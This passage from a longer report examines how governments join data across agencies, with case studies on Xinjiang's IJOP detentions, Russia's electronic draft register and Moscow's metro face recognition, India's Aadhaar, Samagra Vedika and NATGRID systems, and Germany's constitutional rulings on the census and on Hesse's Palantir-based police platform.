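The central system may contain statistical models that are not visible in the app, but the mass detentions did not depend on them. The clearest use of machine learning was at the start of the process, where it turned faces in a crowd into records that a simple rule could use.

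### One week in June 2017

Another leaked briefing, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in the week of June 19 to 25. In it, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command reported that the platform had sent local governments the names of 24,412 people flagged as "suspicious persons".

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
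|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Temporarily impossible to detain | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant an internment camp, so about two-thirds of the people flagged were detained. The Chinese government told the Guardian, one of ICIJ's partners, that the leaked papers were "pure fabrication". Mulvenon judged them authentic because they followed every convention of the classified Chinese documents he had seen.

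The local figures suggest that officials still had some influence over the result. Hotan prefecture sent 3,017 of its 3,282 flagged residents (92%) to camps or criminal detention, while Kezhou sent 822 of 2,596 (32%). The prefectures' counts of flagged residents add up to 200 more than the overall total, so at least one number is wrong, but an error of that size cannot explain the gap between the two rates. Either the platform flagged different kinds of people in the two places or the local authorities treated similar people differently.

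The Command was dissatisfied with the week's work. Some people on the list had moved away, some had died and other people were still using their papers, and students and public employees were "difficult to handle". The Command told the prefectures to try harder because it considered anyone who was difficult to check a hidden danger, even if no evidence had been found against them.

Human Rights Watch (2020) examined a leaked list from Aksu, another of the four prefectures, that gives officials' reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people between mid-2016 and late 2018. The platform flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and reached her sister. Another person was detained for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about 10% of cases, but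 did not allege that any of those people had committed, plotted or supported violence.

The government defends its policy as counterterrorism. Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013 on, and the Chinese embassy in London said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Even if this is true, it does not show that the platform identified attackers, because over the same period the state also filled the streets with police and detained as many as a million people. The reasons given in the Aksu cases suggest that most of the people the platform flagged were leading ordinary lives.

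### The work behind the flags

The authorities still needed a large workforce after joining the data. Kang reports that they recruited nearly 100,000 officers and connected more than 7,000 police outposts, many of them only a few hundred meters apart. From 2014 the regional government also sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit homes. Each flag led to another visit, which produced more data that the platform could use to raise flags.

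People who do this much work get tired, and some stop doing it properly. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that villages had quotas for arrests, so his colleagues began to detain drunkards, people who argued with neighbors and people they considered lazy. Later, they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked, "You didn't go anywhere?", accepted a yes, and filled in the form. He was not sure whether they had changed out of conscience or exhaustion.

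Quiet refusal of this kind can restrain a government, and the platform was partly a tool for preventing it. The app scores officials on the tasks they complete, records their location when they submit information, and lets superiors follow their work. Officials also complied out of fear. A civil servant named Liu Yuliang told the AP that he took part in the arrest of a young police officer who had himself sent many people to the camps. Officials also learned not to question the system's results. Superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", although cameras often misidentified people and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly labeled high-risk could be released.

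Newer AI could do some of the work that exhausted these officials, such as reading reports and checking excuses against other records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found data center projects in Xinjiang in government documents from 2024 and 2025, a sign of continued investment. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (HRIC, May 2026) described reporting on private companies' tools for building detailed profiles of individuals and predicting what they will do. Neither source establishes that IJOP itself now uses such tools.

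Separate databases alone would probably not have protected the Uyghurs. Officials said the lack of connections hampered the police in 2009, but the Communist Party controlled every agency that held data and could order them all to connect. Nobody outside this chain of command appears to have had a say in the detentions either, since Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part. No rule limited the platform's data to its original purpose, so officials also used it to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose workers for transfer to factories elsewhere in China.

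### Data integration in the rest of China

Chinese police outside Xinjiang can also follow selected people closely. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. The government receives data on their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls. They have tried about 20 times in recent years to take their complaint to Beijing, and men have often seized them before they could leave. The authorities recorded spending about $37,000 to stop them.

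Tracking one family is much easier than joining the records of 1.4 billion people. Even IJOP seems to lack full links to other provinces' systems. When officials investigate a person who has gone off-grid, one of the options they can select is that the person has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that a platform linked to other provinces' systems should already have that information. CETC won a contract to build a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims, but researchers do not know how the police use it.

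China's agencies guard their data much as agencies do elsewhere. *Information capacity and social order* (Chen and Greitens, 2022), a study of local governments, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to how the Chinese state collects information. Officials often had the information already, but it was held in "information islands", separate bureaucracies that did not share it. Local governments bought integration platforms to connect them. The study finds that these platforms strengthen local rule by making it easier for superiors to hold bureaucrats to account and by making the local state better at defusing protest.

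The first effect can also help citizens. If a complaint about a polluted well passes from the water office to the health office and back, superiors can use a shared platform to see who has failed to act. But the same record helps the government calm or break up a protest about the well before it spreads. Both uses depend on superiors seeing what lower officials know and have done about it, as they can with the app in Xinjiang.

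The social credit system is the best-known example of integration that fell short. In 2014 the central government promised a national system by 2020. *China's Social Credit Score* (Brussee, 2022) showed that the system is a loose collection of regulatory files, blacklists and local experiments, rather than the single score for every citizen that foreign commentators often describe. Much of it concerns companies, and very little of it uses AI. Some parts still have real force without a score. The Supreme People's Court keeps a list of people, mostly debtors, who have not obeyed court judgments, and ticketing systems block them from buying seats on planes and high-speed trains.

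Chinese authorities did not always protect the data they brought together. In the summer of 2022, an anonymous seller offered what he described as the Shanghai police's records on one billion people, about 23 terabytes, for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. Reporters called people named in a sample and confirmed details of their police reports, but nobody has confirmed the full count. Security researchers found that a control panel for the database had been open on the internet without a password for more than a year. The leak gave outsiders, including criminals, access to files that the people in them had no right to see.

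The Chinese government is still trying to make its agencies share data. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued national rules on government data sharing that took effect in August 2025. Each agency must list its data in a common catalog and classify every item as open to all other agencies, shareable under conditions, or closed. An agency that receives a request for conditional data has ten working days to answer. The government probably set deadlines because agencies were not sharing freely. Agencies may not collect again what they can get from one another, and may use shared data only for the purpose they stated. The purpose rule could keep a clerk from snooping, but it offers little protection against the leadership, because no independent court or regulator can enforce it against the Party.

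On this evidence, Xinjiang looks like an exception that took extraordinary money, staff and coercion to achieve. China's other systems could still do harm, because suppressing protest may not require a complete file on everyone.

### Unrest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) tests whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the purchases reduce unrest later. It measures purchases using government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, and unrest using 9,267 events from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world.

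Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, but this could be because cities with unrest were also growing or becoming richer. To test this, the economists used daily weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection to a police force's long-term plans. When they counted only the unrest that local weather could account for, purchases still rose.

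The study used weather again to measure the effect of facial recognition on protest. Good protest weather led to less unrest in cities where the police had bought more of the technology, which suggests that it reduced protest. Spending on repression also helped fund the companies that supplied the technology. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49% more software than before, some of it for private customers.

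This is better evidence than most on whether AI helps autocrats, but it leaves some doubt about how. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the effect may come from the cameras and AI together. News databases miss protests that censors hide, and a city with better surveillance may also be better at hiding them. Purchase records also cannot show whether the cameras helped police catch organizers or frightened people into staying home. Either way, the police got results without a system as complete as IJOP.

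### Russia's draft register

Russia's new register has a narrower purpose. Until 2023, an official had to hand a draft summons to a man in person and get his signature. Men avoided the draft by living away from their official address or not opening the door. When President Putin called up 300,000 reservists for the war in Ukraine in September 2022, the army's paper files were so poor that recruiters summoned men who were too old, were ill or had died. Hundreds of thousands of others left the country.

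On April 11, 2023, the State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed a law creating a unified register of everyone liable for military service and a public register of summonses. The Duma passed the law in a single day, and Putin signed it three days later.

First, the register receives data the army wants, such as a man's address, job, studies and fitness, from the tax service, the interior ministry, the courts, universities, employers and health bodies. The agencies keep their own databases, so the register is a central store fed by a federated system. Much of the data reaches it through an existing data exchange layer for Russian government bodies.

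Next, the recruitment office issues an electronic summons, which appears in the man's account on Gosuslugi, the state's public services website. The summons legally counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if he has not opened it or has deleted his account.

From the day the summons counts as delivered, the man may not leave Russia. If he has not reported within 20 days of the appointed date, he also may not drive, register a car or an apartment, take out a loan, or register as self-employed or as a sole trader. The restrictions end when he reports to the recruitment office.

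The law has applied to the whole country since 2023, but the system behind it was introduced late and in stages. The government began a trial in September 2024 in three regions, Ryazan, Sakhalin and Mari El, and missed its target dates for a national launch. For the autumn 2025 draft, the defense ministry said it would send electronic summonses in those regions and Moscow. Lawyers who advise conscripts reported the first cases of men finding exit or driving bans in their accounts. In December 2025 Grigory Sverdlin, who runs an organization that helps Russians avoid the war, said that hackers had broken into Mikord, a company that had worked on the register, and damaged its systems. The defense ministry replied that the register was working normally.

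Another law made conscription year-round from January 2026, allowing recruitment offices to issue summonses and hold medical examinations in any month. A decree set the 2026 intake at 261,000 men. As of late 2026, the legal powers apply nationwide, the register exists, and electronic summonses have operated in at least four of Russia's more than 80 regions. No good public evidence shows that every region runs the whole process, from agency data to automatic penalty, without officials intervening. Recruiters still use paper summonses, which remain valid.

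### Moscow's metro cameras

Moscow police use facial recognition cameras in the metro, through a system called Sfera, to find people on their lists. The city promoted the technology partly as a convenient way for passengers to pay without a card or phone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six surveillance and targeting systems, reports that by 2022 the police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before they had done anything.

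The 141 known cases are few compared with the nearly 20,000 detentions at antiwar protests across Russia in 2022 counted by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests. Police made most of those detentions by seizing people in the street. The 141 may be an undercount, since police don't have to tell detainees how they found them. Even so, ordinary policing was evidently the main reason the protests ended. The cameras gave police a way to find known protesters between protests, before they could join the next one.

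In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently using live facial recognition, and a court fined him 20,000 rubles. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. But Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in 2022 and no longer carried out the court's judgments. Russian law also offers little protection, because its 2022 limits on handling biometric data exempt the police and security services.

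Russian authorities have started to link the draft with video surveillance. In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, said that recruiters would use the city's cameras to find out where conscripts were living. A man who ignores his summons may thus face an exit ban through one system while recruiters use another to look for him on his way to work.

### Penalties that need few officials

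A government that enforces an unpopular order manually needs many people to cooperate. Suppose 100,000 men ignore a summons. If an officer needs two hours to find each man and get his signature, the job takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 officers. If five agencies must then each decide whether to penalize each man, officials have to make 500,000 decisions. Any official can lose a file, take a bribe, warn a friend, or decide that the order is wrong.

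When enforcement is automatic, the government sets a rule and a program applies it to everyone. Thousands of officials no longer have to act for the rule to be enforced, as long as they follow their usual procedures. At the car registry, the software rejects a draft evader's application without the clerk having to decide anything. To help him, she would have to work around the software, which would probably leave a record with her name on it.

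The penalties can run automatically because they work by withholding things. Modern states have made travel, driving, property and credit depend on database entries, which a program can block without physical force. A program cannot take a man to a barracks, so Russia still needs police to seize those who stay hidden, doctors to examine them and officers to train them. A man who works for cash and never travels may avoid conscription for a long time. Xinjiang's detentions could not run automatically either, because people had to make the arrests and guard the camps.

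Automatic penalties are also common in democracies, often for good reasons. The United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and few people consider this authoritarian. Fixed rules can also reduce favoritism and bribery. But American parents can contest the debt in an independent court, and legislators whom voters can remove set the threshold. Russians can also appeal an exit ban, but the judges who hear these appeals have rarely obstructed the war effort.

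A central register increases the risk of power concentration because a ruler can easily change whom it targets. Once the border service, the banks and the car registry all enforce penalties from one register, the government can extend them to another group, such as people who have attended a protest, by adding names or amending a rule. It does not have to recruit a new force or persuade each agency again. AI would increase the risk if it chose the names, for example by searching messages for signs of dissent, though there is no public evidence that Russia's draft register does this.

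A ruler can exercise this control even when agencies store their data separately. Russia's car registry, for example, can keep its files on its own servers and still block a sale when instructed to. The ruler needs only a connection between the agencies and a reliable way to tell each one which person an instruction concerns.

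## India: one identity number across many databases

India has given nearly every resident a number that separate agencies can use to identify the person an instruction concerns. The twelve-digit Aadhaar number was introduced in 2009 to let people prove their identity, mainly to welfare offices. Germany is similarly extending its tax number to other registers, and US officials use Social Security numbers to check voters' citizenship. India's scheme is the largest of this kind, with about 1.3 billion numbers issued. Indian agencies still keep most of their records in their own databases.

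### What the central store holds

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar's single central database, the Central Identities Data Repository. For each person it holds a name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans, and often a phone number. When someone enrolls, software compares their biometrics with everyone else's so that nobody gets two numbers. The law forbids UIDAI from recording religion, caste, income or medical history. Someone who captured only this database would know who people are and where they live, but not much about what they do.

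Authentication adds little data to UIDAI's repository. At a ration shop, which sells subsidized food, a customer gives her number and presses a finger on a scanner. UIDAI explains that a licensed intermediary sends both over a private line to the repository, which compares the print with the one on file under that number and returns a digitally signed yes or no. A fuller version, used for opening bank accounts, returns her name, address and photograph. UIDAI logs which organization made the request and when, but the law bars it from collecting the purpose of the request.

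Fingerprint checks sometimes fail, especially for manual workers and old people. An official study quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018) put accuracy at 96.5% with a person's best finger and 99.3% with two. At the higher rate, about nine million of 1.3 billion people would be unable to prove who they are by fingerprint.

### How seeding joins the files

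"Seeding" means writing a person's Aadhaar number into other organizations' records. A ration file might list Lakshmi Devi, a bank K. Laxmi, and a phone company Lakshmi D. at an old address. A clerk could spend an hour deciding whether these are the same woman. Once all three records carry her Aadhaar number, anyone with access to the three files can join them with one line of database code, for her and for every other customer. UIDAI does not take part in this and cannot see it.

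Its planners wanted the number to be widely used. Mainstream Weekly quotes a confidential UIDAI document, leaked in 2009, that proposed printing the number on birth certificates so that it would identify a child through immunization, school and voting. The Dutch statistics chief of 1938 had similar hopes for his population cards. By 2023, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can public trust endure in India amid high surveillance?*, officials had linked Aadhaar to dozens of databases, including bank accounts, vehicle registrations, SIM cards and voter lists. The ITU's *e-KYC use cases in digital financial services* describes a central index for payments, called a "mapper", that links each customer's Aadhaar number to a mobile number and bank accounts, so that a ministry can send money to a person without knowing where they bank.

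A common identifier is only reliable if the data linked to it is entered correctly. After Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh, linked his Aadhaar number to his ration card in 2016, his name disappeared from the card and his photograph appeared on another card in a city 250 kilometers away. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Fake ration cards or faulty Aadhaar data* reports that he lost his rations.

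In the early 2010s UIDAI helped several states build data warehouses called "state resident data hubs", which held residents' Aadhaar numbers, names, addresses and photographs, but not their biometrics. States could attach their own welfare, land and pension records. In 2018 a security researcher, Srinivas Kodali, found that an Andhra Pradesh housing website let any visitor search for families by religion or caste and find their homes on a map. Aadhaar's designers had kept religion and caste out of the central database, but the state had collected them elsewhere.

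### Samagra Vedika: joining records without the number

Telangana, a southern state of more than 30 million people, joins records without relying on seeding. Its system, Samagra Vedika, searches as many as 30 government databases and builds a profile of a person from records that appear to match. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, is the best account of how the system works. The company Posidex built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state began using it for food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

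A family in Telangana is ineligible for a food card if it owns a car, runs a shop or has a member in a regular job. When an official checks an applicant, the software searches the vehicle, property tax and employment files for that person. Names and addresses vary so much between files that exact matching would miss most people, so a machine learning program scores how similar two records are and treats a close enough pair as one person. If the matched record shows that the family breaks any of the rules, the software tags the applicant as ineligible. Officials may overrule it but must give reasons and evidence.

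A loose threshold for matching records finds more concealed cars, but it also wrongly links more poor families to strangers' cars. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that a state which has paid for such a system has to find enough fraud to justify the cost, which pushes it toward a loose threshold. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that the system is so opaque that outsiders can hardly study its effects. Telangana refused to release the source code, saying that Posidex had rights over it.

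Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior information technology official, told South First that the algorithm now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. That figure doesn't show how many honest applicants the algorithm wrongly flags. For example, if 20,000 out of one million families secretly owned a car, a program that caught 95% of the owners would flag 19,000 of them. If it also wrongly linked 2% of the other 980,000 families to somebody's car, it would flag another 19,600, and just over half of the flagged families would be innocent.

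### Bismillah Bee's ration card

Bismillah Bee was a 67-year-old widow when the investigators met her. She peeled garlic for a living and shared three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. The state had cancelled her family's food card in 2016. She applied to renew it and waited four years. In 2021, while her husband was dying of cancer, officials rejected her application on the grounds that the family owned a car.

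Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and nobody visited the house to check.

A local nonprofit, ASEEM, helped her obtain the car's registration number and trace its real owner. Officials then agreed that the algorithm had made a mistake but refused her again, saying the family earned too much. The investigators found that it did not. She also qualified as a widow and as a person over 60. The card had entitled her household to as much as 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. In January 2024, more than seven years after the cancellation, she was still waiting.

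By then her case had reached the Supreme Court as part of a petition that the activist SQ Masood filed for excluded families. In April 2022 the court ordered Telangana to carry out field checks on all 1.9 million cards it had cancelled since 2016. The judges said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them, according to The News Minute.

About 492,000 households applied for the check. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. At the same rate, the remaining applications would reveal about 21,500 more wrongly cancelled cards. The state had earlier claimed that it linked a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of the errors.

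The 7.5% is a rough guide at best. People with a good case were more likely to apply, so the rate among all deleted cards may be lower. It could also be higher, because officials who would not accept Bee's evidence were judging the applications, and the poorest families may never have heard of the court's order. The figure also includes cards the state cancelled for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The investigators had visited three families with genuine claims whom the system excluded, and the state had restored thousands of cards, although Ranjan told South First that the press had found only one such applicant.

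Other states have had similar trouble. The Reporters' Collective's *AI Series* found that Haryana's family database listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the central government is now bringing AI into its rural jobs scheme to flag irregularities, while people make the final decision. Telangana's officials also had the final decision, but they had to provide evidence and a written explanation only when they overruled the software.

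### What Aadhaar saves, and for whom

The Indian government cites an estimate that direct payments and Aadhaar checks have saved 3.48 trillion rupees (roughly $40 billion), more than half of it in food subsidies. Theft was a real problem, with dealers selling subsidized grain on the open market and officials drawing benefits for people who did not exist. Aadhaar also helps poor people. Someone with no other papers can now open a bank account, and a laborer from Bihar can collect his family's grain ration in Mumbai, which he couldn't do when the ration depended on a village shop's paper list.

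Critics object mainly to how savings are counted. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports nearly 25 million deletions nationwide. Many of those cards were duplicates or belonged to people who had died or families who had moved, but counting every deleted card as money saved would also count Bismillah Bee's lost rice as a saving. For cooking gas, India's national auditor found in 2016 that falling fuel prices explained over 90% of a drop in subsidy spending that ministers had credited largely to better targeting.

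Two large randomized experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar are better evidence than either side's totals. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric smartcards that predated Aadhaar's spread cut theft from a rural jobs program by about 41% and got workers their wages faster, with no sign that the poorest were worse off. In Jharkhand, requiring people to authenticate with Aadhaar to buy subsidized food did not by itself reduce theft, and people who had not yet linked a number lost about 10% of their benefits. When Jharkhand later used the transaction records to cut shops' grain supplies, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that genuine recipients received. How a state treats a failed match seems to matter at least as much as the technology. The Andhra Pradesh program aimed to make payment easier for workers, and officials there did not insist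 on the card when it failed.

### The 2018 judgment

In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), five judges of the Supreme Court decided whether Aadhaar violated the right to privacy, which the court had recognized as fundamental a year earlier. Four upheld most of the scheme. Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for three of them, accepted that people who needed benefits had no real choice about enrolling, but found the intrusion small and the aim of feeding the poor important enough to justify it. He also doubted that the state could build profiles with Aadhaar, because UIDAI collects little and does not learn why anyone authenticates.

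The majority did set limits, and Parliament and ministers have since loosened several of them.

| Use of Aadhaar | The court in 2018 | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | Allowed the state to require it | Unchanged |
| Income tax | Allowed compulsory linking to the tax number | Unchanged |
| Bank accounts and SIM cards | Struck down compulsory linking | A 2019 act lets customers use it voluntarily |
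| Other private companies | Struck down use under a mere contract | Rules from 2025 let companies apply for approval to use it for services in the public interest |
| Disclosure for national security | Struck down disclosure on a joint secretary's order; wanted a higher rank and preferably a judge | The 2019 act requires a more senior official, but no judge |
| UIDAI's authentication logs | Cut storage from five years to six months | Regulations from 2021 kept the six months |

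Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole act, first because of how it passed. The government had labeled it a money bill, which the lower house can enact without the consent of the upper house, where the government lacked a majority. He called this a fraud on the constitution. He also rejected the majority's view of profiling, reasoning that once every database carries the number, the number links them, and anyone with access to them can reconstruct a person's life.

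Chandrachud was right on the technical point. The majority examined what UIDAI could see, but the states and ministries that hold the seeded files are the ones that join them. Strict limits on UIDAI would not have helped Bismillah Bee, since Samagra Vedika could match her husband by name. Freely available language models were good at this kind of messy matching in Dasanaike's tests, so a court ruling that removed the common identifier today would slow a determined government less than it would have in 2018.

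Parliament passed a general data protection law in 2023, but it lets the central government exempt any agency it names, on grounds such as security and public order. The law also narrowed citizens' access to official records that contain personal information, access that journalists had relied on to investigate welfare systems. In February 2026, The Reporters' Collective (2026) asked the Supreme Court to undo this change.

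Police can also get Aadhaar numbers by asking for them. Jahnavi and Priya (2026) report that officers in one part of Hyderabad have collected the details of 63,000 domestic workers, including Aadhaar numbers, by urging employers to enroll their workers. The police present this as crime prevention and deny that it raises privacy concerns.

### NATGRID

The National Intelligence Grid, or NATGRID, lets police and intelligence agencies run a federated search across separate databases. The government announced it in December 2009, a year after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai. One of the plotters, David Headley, had visited India repeatedly to scout targets, but his visa, travel and hotel records were held separately and nobody compared them.

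Vision IAS's *'Natgrid', the search engine of digital authoritarianism* (2026) summarizes a critical essay in the newspaper The Hindu. It lists 11 central agencies that use Natgrid, 21 categories of data such as travel, finance and telecommunications, and about 45,000 requests a month. State police now also have access. UnderstandUPSC's *Intelligence Grid and NPR* adds that the system classifies requests as non-sensitive, sensitive or highly sensitive.

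In December 2025, The Hindu reported that NATGRID could now query the National Population Register (summarized in Vision IAS's *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register*, 2025). The register lists 1.19 billion residents by family. Officials compiled it in 2010 under citizenship law and updated it in 2015, and many Muslims fear that it will become the basis for a national list of citizens that could exclude them. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Security, Surveillance and Data Sharing* cites a 2013 report that the Home Ministry had already permitted the link.

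In 2017 a minister said that the government would not link Aadhaar to NATGRID, according to Biometric Update. But the 2015 update of the population register also collected Aadhaar numbers, and no public document settles whether NATGRID's users can see that field. If they can, they have the common identifier without access to UIDAI's database, and the minister's promise would offer almost no protection even if the government kept it.

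*NATGRID* (2026), from Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement, praises NATGRID's newer analytical tool, Gandiva, for turning a passive search platform into an active one. Gandiva determines whether scattered records belong to one person, compares photographs with identity records, and maps links between people. It can also suggest connections that no officer has asked about. Supporters and critics agree on roughly what it does, but the government has published no error rates. A face search that wrongly matched one person in a million would return about 1,000 strangers from a billion photographs.

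At 45,000 requests a month, officers would need about 2,200 years to look up everyone in the population register once. The known volume therefore does not amount to mass surveillance, but it is more than enough for following journalists and opposition politicians. Officers' time now limits the number of requests, and software that generates its own leads could remove that limit.

Ministers want police to use NATGRID more. In December 2025 Home Minister Amit Shah urged police chiefs to make it mandatory in certain investigations and to replace "Need to Know" with "Duty to Share", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Shri Amit Shah inaugurates 'Anti-Terrorism Conference-2025' in New Delhi* (2025). The same day he launched a database of organized criminals, built with NATGRID's help. An official told the news agency ANI that the database "works like ChatGPT", in a story carried by LatestLY.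 By the summer of 2026, police forces were ranked nationally by how much they used NATGRID. Webindia123's *Tripura Police secures first position in usage of NATGRID* (2026) reports the small state's pride at using the system more than any other force in June. Ranking forces by usage rewards officers for searching, whether or not they have a good reason.

NATGRID already receives highway toll payment data, and *Centre proposes integration of toll monitoring centres with NATGRID* (Sultan, 2026) describes a plan to connect the toll monitoring centers themselves. The transport ministry also plans to offer agencies images from number plate cameras, through a system that will take one or two years to become fully operational.

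The case for NATGRID is strongest for its original purpose, finding plotters whose records are scattered across many databases. But the controls on it are weak. It has no statute of its own, and in June 2011 the government made it an "exempt organisation" under the freedom of information law, as Moneylife reported. Officers can run a query without a judge's warrant, and no independent body publishes audits of the access logs. Campaigners have challenged India's surveillance systems in the Delhi High Court.

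India's vehicle registry shows how widely access to government data can spread, and that the data holder can withdraw it. The government had issued 25,314 login credentials to private companies, which made 17 million queries between 2024 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Private firms made 17 million queries on vehicle databases between 2024-2026* (2026). In September 2026 a security firm described a Telegram service that sold vehicle records for five rupees a lookup. The government has since cut off the companies' access. An agency that cut off NATGRID in the same way would go against the home minister, whose ministry runs NATGRID and who has urged central agencies and state police to treat sharing data as a duty.

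## Germany: constitutional limits on combining police and government data

German law bars government agencies from passing on personal data or using it for a new purpose unless a statute permits it, and the constitution limits what such a statute may allow. This applies whether the data is held in one database or many. Germany is therefore a test of how well law can keep government data separate once software makes it easy to combine.

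### The 1983 census judgment

In early 1983 West Germany was preparing a census that covered religion, jobs, sources of income, commuting and housing. The census act also allowed municipalities to use the answers to correct their population registers, and statistical offices to pass individual records, without names, to ministries and other authorities. According to the legal scholar Albers (2024), the act led to mass protest and more than a thousand constitutional complaints.

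In December, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1983) upheld the census questions but struck down most of the data sharing. It derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people decide in principle who may know and use their personal data. The judges also argued that people who expect the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay home, and that democracy depends on citizens taking part.

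The state may limit this right and demand information when an important public interest requires it, but a clear statute must name the purpose, and the demand must be proportionate. Agencies may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes not yet defined. They may use what they collect only for the statutory purpose, and the law must protect this limit even when one agency asks another for routine help. Under this principle, which lawyers call the informational separation of powers, the police do not automatically get access to the tax office's data, although both belong to the same state.

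The court allowed a partial exception for statistics, because nobody can list every future use of a census in advance. In return, statistical offices had to keep the answers confidential and remove identifying details as early as possible. The plan to use census answers to correct the population registers broke that condition. The act barred officials from using the answers against anyone, but register offices passed data on to other agencies, so residents could not foresee who would receive their answers.

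The court also held that no data is insignificant under automatic processing, because a trivial fact can become revealing when linked to others. It approved the census partly because officials could not link the answers to other agencies' files, and said it would have judged differently if a uniform personal identifier had let them do so. Denmark had taken its census from registers two years earlier, but the German court, for the same reason, did not accept existing registers as a less intrusive substitute for the questionnaire.

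### How Hesse joined its police files

In 2017 Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, bought a program called Gotham from the American data analysis company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state's police kept their files in separate systems, each with its own users and purposes. The state government argued that this separation caused police to miss clues, and said that the murders by the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people between 2000 and 2007, had exposed problems with the flow of information.

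The Bundesverfassungsgericht's second major judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), describes how the platform worked. The platform was a warehouse, in the sense used for the housing office, inside one police force. It copied data at regular intervals from three databases, which held law enforcement records, files on every case the police handled, and information kept for future investigations. It also took in phone connection records, the contents of seized phones, and messages between police stations. Data from other states or the federal government came in only on request, and the platform had no direct connection to the internet.

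Officers once had to search each system separately and compare the results by hand. With the software, an officer could now start from a suspect's name and follow links to a car, an accident involving the car, and a witness to the accident. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organization that supported the court challenge, warned that the software could link two people just because they shared an address or a football club.

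Many of the people in the data had done nothing wrong, since the case files covered witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people in traffic accidents. When the judges asked about such people, Hesse's interior ministry replied that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because an entry in the system made a person involved. A single request to a phone company for all the phones near one mast added about 100,000 pieces of data.

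At the time of the December 2022 hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The police were responding to a danger in 2,000 of these cases and trying to prevent crimes that might happen later in the other 12,000.

### Why joining lawful data was a new intrusion

The police already held all of this data lawfully, and the two state governments presented the software as a more powerful form of ordinary detective work. The Bundesverfassungsgericht partly agreed. It noted that the police have always compared information from different sources and accepted that the software served a legitimate aim that less intrusive methods could not achieve as well.

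The court nevertheless required two separate justifications, the first of which is for reusing data. Police may treat old information as a lead if the same authority is doing the same task to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court asks whether the police would be allowed to collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. If they tapped a phone to solve a murder, for example, they may not use the recordings to look for shoplifters, because no judge would authorize a wiretap for shoplifting. Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

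The second justification is that automated analysis can intrude more deeply than the original data collection did. The judges reasoned that purpose limitation dates from a time when people compared data themselves, so the police could learn only what they had time to work out. Automated analysis is designed to remove that limit. It can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could assemble by hand.

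Both states objected that their police did not use the more alarming methods and that the software could not yet perform some of them. The court held that this made no difference, because it judged the statutes by everything they allowed, including what better software might do later. A legislature that does not limit the methods therefore has to justify the most powerful tool its wording permits.

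### Matching the threshold to the data and the method

The court did not ban automated analysis. It made the conditions depend on how deeply the analysis can intrude.

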